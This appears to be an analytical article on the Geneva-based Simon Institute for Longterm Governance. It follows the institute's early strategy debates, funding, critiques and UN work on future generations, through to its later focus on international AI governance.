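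The journal *Complexity* received the paper in April 2021, accepted it in March 2022 after major revisions and published it the following month. *Government Information Quarterly* rejected a third submission, the review of four ways to improve group decisions. The acceptance gave the institute one of the five signs of success it had set itself, research that had passed peer review. But the accepted paper was, by its own account, not meant to be directly useful to policymakers, while the rejected review had the most bearing on the institute's training. A single rejection doesn't prove a paper wrong, but it left the practical side of the mission without the endorsement of peer review.

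### Trust first or a public campaign?

The most thorough discussion of the strategy was in the comments on the launch announcement. The founders had written that public attention can easily backfire on an organisation without enough capacity, so they planned to build trust within policy networks before anyone campaigned for recommendations. Michael Aird, a longtermist researcher who had commented on the draft, found this reasonable but questioned it in detail.

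Aird pointed out that an organisation could instead research what to recommend, or quietly put specific proposals to a few key policymakers, which might work especially well for cheap, technical policies that most people ignore. Seifert answered that quiet advocacy was part of building capacity, because it helps identify allies and allows small tests. For the time being, the institute would keep its message general, saying that the long-term future deserves more weight and that the world neglects catastrophic threats. It would give specific advice only on how officials make decisions.

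Aird also raised the possibility, which he did not believe, that some opportunities would close so soon that it was worth accepting a higher risk of backfire. Seifert sympathised but thought it risky to rush without finished policy designs. He would try to seize a sudden opportunity only if the designs were ready or the institute could work directly with the policymakers. He thought that if an existential catastrophe was very close, the institute could do little beyond helping key people to coordinate, and alarmism would quickly use up the credibility it had only begun to build.

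Aird asked whether historical cases supported building capacity first. Seifert cited research, mostly from the United States, that found a correlation between advocates' performance and their contacts and knowledge of institutions, but none between a campaign's budget and its success. Aird, who had not checked the studies, became slightly more favourable to working from the inside. A small shift was about right, since well-connected advocates may choose causes that are easier to win, and large budgets may achieve little because opponents also spend heavily. Findings about American lobbying may also not apply to the UN.

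Aird's best counterexamples were climate change and the civil rights movement, where he thought public pressure had helped create openings for new policy. Seifert replied that "public advocacy doesn't create windows of opportunity, it creates windows of implementation". Politicians under pressure want to be seen to act and will take whatever looks best at the time, so campaigners should wait until a good proposal is ready. This is a sensible warning about timing, but it doesn't really answer the examples, because without public pressure a finished proposal may never be considered. The institute's simulation can't settle the question either, because it doesn't include voters.

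Seifert added that international civil servants have no voters to mobilise. Aird responded that members of the European Parliament do, and that UN delegates answer to governments, which depend on voters. Seifert did not answer this point. They agreed that longtermists as a whole should prepare for both near and distant opportunities, and that the institute could concentrate on the more distant ones.

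Seifert expected the institute to have most of its impact in 5 to 20 years, between 2026 and 2041. One possible milestone was the UN's reassessment of its 2030 development agenda. He thought the institute should be able to take meaningful action within five years, but that a new organisation could not sustainably act with urgency because established ones would first want to see whether it lasted. The board was due to judge the institute after two years, long before most of the expected impact, so it would have to rely on signs of progress.

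## How the plan fared, from 2021 to the focus on AI

### The first year

In spring 2022, the Simon Institute reviewed its first twelve months. It had received about CHF 144,000 ($156,000), much closer to the minimum the founders had asked for at the launch than to the maximum. Only Seifert worked for it full-time. Stauffer depended on his salary from the University of Geneva and gave the institute at most 60 per cent of a working week.

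On this budget, the institute counted 18 events with 504 attendees, and 14 publications. Ten of the events were talks, nearly all to universities, research centres and effective altruist groups, so many of the attendees were probably not policymakers. An event on information overload was closer to the mission. It had speakers from the European Commission and the World Health Organization, and the 80 people who came rated it good or excellent.

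COVID-19 prevented most in-person work. UN meetings in March and July 2021 moved online, and the institute's long workshops did not fit the shorter slots. Its only in-person public event was a talk by Lalitha Sundaram, a Cambridge researcher on biological risks, held alongside a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. Few people attended the talk.

The tabletop exercise on engineered pandemics also had problems unrelated to COVID-19. Diplomats struggled to find three hours for it, and many would have needed security clearance to take part. The founders could have expected the lack of time, since Stauffer's interviewees had told him by 2020 that nobody had time to work on decision-making. The founders decided to take the exercise to places where their audience already had clearance, such as diplomatic missions and training programmes. But they acknowledged that these are more often national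 than international, which is awkward for an institute that had chosen multilateral work.

A two-day online workshop with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk went better. About 30 people took part, half researchers and half people working on risk management in international organisations. Afterwards, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction told the institute it wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better.

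### Why funders held back

The institute asked EA Funds for about $600,000 in six proposals and got $46,000, or roughly 8 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term future, rejected an application to fund network-building and gave no comment. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, considered the institute promising but wanted more of a track record before recommending it.

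The institute understood the main worry to be downside risk. Its plans were ambitious and public, and the founders had little experience of policy work in which a mistake could hurt other longtermists. For example, a clumsy briefing might convince a diplomat that existential risk is a fringe concern, and the next group to approach her would have to change her mind.

The EA Infrastructure Fund therefore paid for a minimal version of the institute and planned to reassess after March 2022. In return, the institute agreed not to pursue other grants above CHF 100,000 until then. Some caution about a two-person organisation was reasonable, but the cap seems harder to justify. It kept away funders who might have judged the risk differently, and the institute could hardly build a track record without money.

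In its review, the institute thought it was unlikely to be causing harm. It reported that longtermists with experience of international policy did not find its work particularly risky, while those who knew the UN less well were more worried. This is some reassurance, but such harm is hard to notice because a diplomat who loses interest usually just stops replying.

Some money came from outside effective altruism. The Swiss government signed an agreement for CHF 50,000 for a project on existential risk governance, and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface signed one for CHF 30,000 for the tabletop exercise. Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. These sums mix signed agreements with money received, so they can't be added to get the year's income. The two agreements suggest that policy organisations saw some value in the work. However, Igor Linkov, a member of the institute's board, led the existential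 risk project, and another board member directed the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, so neither endorsement was fully independent.

### What a dinner was worth

The Simon Institute's most concrete evidence of its value came from a dinner in November 2021. Biosecurity researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute had come to Geneva for a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, and the Simon Institute invited them to dine with senior people from national delegations and international organisations. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time. A longtermist biosecurity grantmaker told the Simon Institute that they would have paid about $50,000 for it, seven to eight times the cost.

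This shows that at least one person who funds such work considered access to diplomats scarce and valuable, and that the institute could provide it cheaply, which is an advantage of being based in Geneva. But the $50,000 was hypothetical, and people can easily overstate what they would pay for something when somebody else has already paid for it. The institute also chose the dinner as one of its best examples, so the dinner is a poor guide to its other events.

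It is also unclear how much of the value the institute added. If there was an even chance that the researchers would have arranged a similar dinner themselves, the institute's share would be $25,000, still more than three times the cost. It is even less clear whether access led to results. The institute wrote that the insights and contacts had already helped other projects, but a delegate can have a frank conversation about engineered pathogens and still vote as her government instructs.

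### Nuño Sempere's critique

Nuño Sempere commented at length on the review after asking the founders whether they wanted criticism that might be too negative and inaccurate. They said they did.

He first questioned whether the UN matters. The United States and Russia had negotiated New START, a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, outside the UN. The Biological Weapons Convention had a very small budget, and the United States was reluctant to work through UN structures. On AI, he thought that an understanding between the United States, China and perhaps Britain to avoid an arms race might already leave the world in a decent position. These are good reasons to think that great powers settle the most dangerous questions among themselves, but weaker evidence about the UN's influence on governments' agendas, which was closer to what the institute hoped to change.

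Sempere also couldn't tell what the institute itself had added, since most of its projects were collaborations. He asked whether the workshop with the Cambridge researchers would have happened anyway, and called the interest of the UN disaster office "extremely non-committal". But the office later wrote a report with the institute on hazards that can escalate, according to the institute's profile on Digital Watch, a site that follows digital policy.

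His third complaint was about the writing. Parts of the review seemed "fake-ish" to him, and he had only a vague idea of how the founders spent most of their time. For example, they claimed "mandates" from UN institutions without explaining what these involved.

Sempere nevertheless thought a grant made sense as a bet on a small chance of a large success. He sketched a model in which the institute influences a UN reform agenda, which influences the next development goals, which influence foreign aid. He suspected the model was wrong and asked for a better one. The probabilities in any such chain multiply, so if each of the three links independently has a one in ten chance of holding, the whole chain has a one in a thousand chance.

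The institute called his points "very reasonable" but did not answer them in detail, because doing so was never the best use of its time. By then it had secured about two years of funding. Skipping a detailed answer was understandable for a tiny team, but it left the two main questions open, and the review had asked the same readers for about $4 million.

When Sempere later reread his comment, he still didn't think he had been "exactly wrong", but felt he had shown too little respect for how hard it is to run an organisation and had set a bar that was "in some sense inhuman". He would now give such feedback in private. He did not withdraw his doubts about the UN or the institute's contribution.

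### Our Common Agenda changes the plan

The reform agenda in Sempere's model was Our Common Agenda, a report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres released on 10 September 2021. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, finm and ab (2021) explained to other effective altruists that Guterres used longtermist language and made concrete proposals. He proposed a special envoy and a declaration for future generations, a report on global risks every five years, and a Summit of the Future in 2023. AI had a minor role in the report. The proposal for a Global Digital Compact included a call to regulate AI so that it is "aligned with shared global values".

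The philosopher Toby Ord had advised on the report. The Simon Institute credited him and staff at two other organisations, not itself, with introducing the idea of existential risk. The institute benefited from their work, and the Secretary-General's office then asked it to help develop the proposals.

The founders had meant to spend their first years improving how officials make decisions, but now they could try to influence particular UN texts. Direct work with policymakers was one of Seifert's conditions for seizing a sudden opportunity, so the change fit his strategy, even though it made training a lower priority.

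In the Simon Institute's *SI OCA Plan* (2022), dated July, the staff counted 15 of the 69 proposals as relevant to long-term governance, two fewer than in the spring review. They considered seven particularly relevant and tractable:

| Proposal | What the institute wanted | Planned resources |
|---|---|---|
| High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism | Recommendations that allow for the long term | High |
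| Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report | An accurate account of catastrophic and existential risks | High |
| Global Digital Compact | Input on the safety of transformative AI | Low to medium |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Coverage of these risks and of people born up to and beyond 2100 | Low to medium |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | A role that covers these risks and unborn generations | Low |
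| Summit of the Future | A chance to shape the UN's priorities | Undecided |
| World Social Summit | A chance to shape the agenda after 2030 | Undecided |

AI was the main subject of only one of the seven. The staff also planned a report on AI for the advisory board and an internal assessment of AI and multilateralism, along with similar assessments of synthetic biology and space. Nothing in the plan suggests that AI would soon displace the other topics.

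The staff openly acknowledged this strategy's main weakness. UN member states would have to approve and pay for the proposals, and no country had clearly come forward to champion them.

### The Declaration on Future Generations

Governments adopted the UN's *Declaration on Future Generations* in September 2024, at a summit held a year later than Guterres had first proposed. The Declaration fulfilled the July 2022 plan only in part. It defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", with no cut-off in 2100, as the institute wanted. But it mentions neither existential nor global catastrophic risk. The closest it comes is a promise to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges".

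The institute did argue for such a definition. A memo for ministers by Hale, Salinas Leyva and colleagues (2023), in *Preparing a UN Declaration on Future Generations*, distinguished future generations from today's youth, and Malou Estier, who worked at the institute, was one of its 15 contributors. She also endorsed a joint submission with José Jaime Villalobos and seven others that proposed a definition very close to the final one. They took it from the Maastricht Principles, a statement on the human rights of future generations. Guterres had already distinguished the two groups in 2021, and Ord had urged him to. The institute was therefore part of a large coalition pushing in a direction the UN had already taken, and the final text does not show whether the institute made a difference.

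The coalition also wanted a special envoy, but governments only took "note" of that proposal, which committed them to nothing. According to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026), the UN's budget committee declined to fund the post in June 2025. *Paragraph 32(a)*, a UN page that tracks the proposal, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of reforms and the UN's finances.

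Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, sees more promise in less visible work. Jamaica and the Netherlands have convened a group of countries that support the Declaration, and the General Assembly will review progress in its session starting in 2028. In March 2026, the European Commission adopted a strategy on fairness between generations and presented it as the EU's contribution to the Pact for the Future, the summit's main agreement. This is some evidence against Sempere's view that the UN hardly matters, though the Commission might have written a similar strategy anyway.

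### The Global Digital Compact

The institute's work on the Compact shows its growing interest in AI. Its 2023 submission, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, describes how staff held three workshops on preparing the UN for the future and then read the submissions others had made by 31 January. They chose to write about foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers could not predict which abilities these models would gain with more computing power, or explain how the models reached their conclusions.

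The institute made four recommendations:

- The UN should build up expertise on AI, partly through scholarships for experts from poorer countries.
- Countries should coordinate independent audits of AI systems through an international forum.
- Governments and companies should report AI incidents publicly and in compatible formats.
- Standards bodies should develop safety standards that work across different national rules.

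This was a clear departure from the launch plan, under which the institute was to make no policy recommendations for the foreseeable future.

The UN released a first draft of the Compact in April 2024, which proposed four new bodies or mechanisms. According to SebastianSchmidt's summary in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI* (2024), the institute wanted governments to distinguish advanced AI from narrower systems and to agree on red lines, thresholds beyond which the risks would be unacceptable. It also criticised the draft for leaving out where and how countries would make decisions about AI.

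*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) notes that governments agreed in the Compact in September 2024 to create such a panel. They also agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither was among the institute's four recommendations. The institute later advised on the design of both, but so did others, including Morse and her co-authors. Hundreds of contributors had also commented on the Compact. The institute advised diplomats privately as well, so it may have had influence that comparing the texts would not show.

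The new bodies at least gave the institute something to work on in Geneva. The first Dialogue met there on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The founders' choice of city looks better for work on AI than it did for work on the UN's general direction.

### Larger grants and a narrower mission

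The institute's finances improved sharply in 2022. By July, it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. The Future Fund grant alone exceeded the $650,000 that the founders said they needed to work full-time for two years. The other grant is perhaps better evidence of growing confidence in the institute, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had previously rejected a different proposal from it.

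The Future Fund depended on the wealth of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. The forum's figure dates from four months before the collapse, so it doesn't show how much of the money the institute kept. The institute continued its work, holding a workshop in January 2023 on adapting the multilateral system to new technologies and later making its submission on the Compact.

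The board was due to judge the two-year trial in mid-March 2023. The institute carried on, so the board presumably did not use its power to close it. That doesn't show that the institute met its five criteria. The test had also become less suitable by then, because the founders had designed it largely around training for policymakers, which COVID-19 disrupted and Our Common Agenda then displaced.

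In the same year, the institute narrowed its focus to AI governance, according to Digital Watch. Its stated reason was that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies of our time". That alone does not explain why the institute should drop biosecurity, where it had some of its best contacts, or its earlier view that a general approach to risk suited diplomats better. The 2023 submission gives a fuller explanation. Workshop participants had identified AI as a priority for the Compact, and the staff thought the UN lacked technical expertise on it. A small organisation could plausibly do more by filling that gap than by covering every risk.

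Funding may also have influenced the institute's decision to focus on AI. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $1,461,194 over two years in general support for the institute and classed the grant under risks from advanced AI. That is about $730,000 a year, more than four times the institute's first-year income. Even if such money did not influence the original decision, it gave the institute a good reason to stay with AI.

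The narrower focus also brought the institute closer to great-power politics. *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a Luma page for an event in San Francisco, lists the institute's priorities until September 2025 as a scientific panel acceptable to both the United States and China, and possible projects on mediation between them. The page praises the institute's neutrality but also argues that the West needs to "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check". Chinese diplomats might find that position hard to reconcile with neutrality. In its first-year review, the institute had warned that using different framings for different audiences might cause confusion.

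The institute's founders still led it in 2026. According to the EA Forum, it now researches international AI governance, brings technical experts and policymakers together, and teaches diplomats and civil servants about the opportunities and risks of frontier AI.
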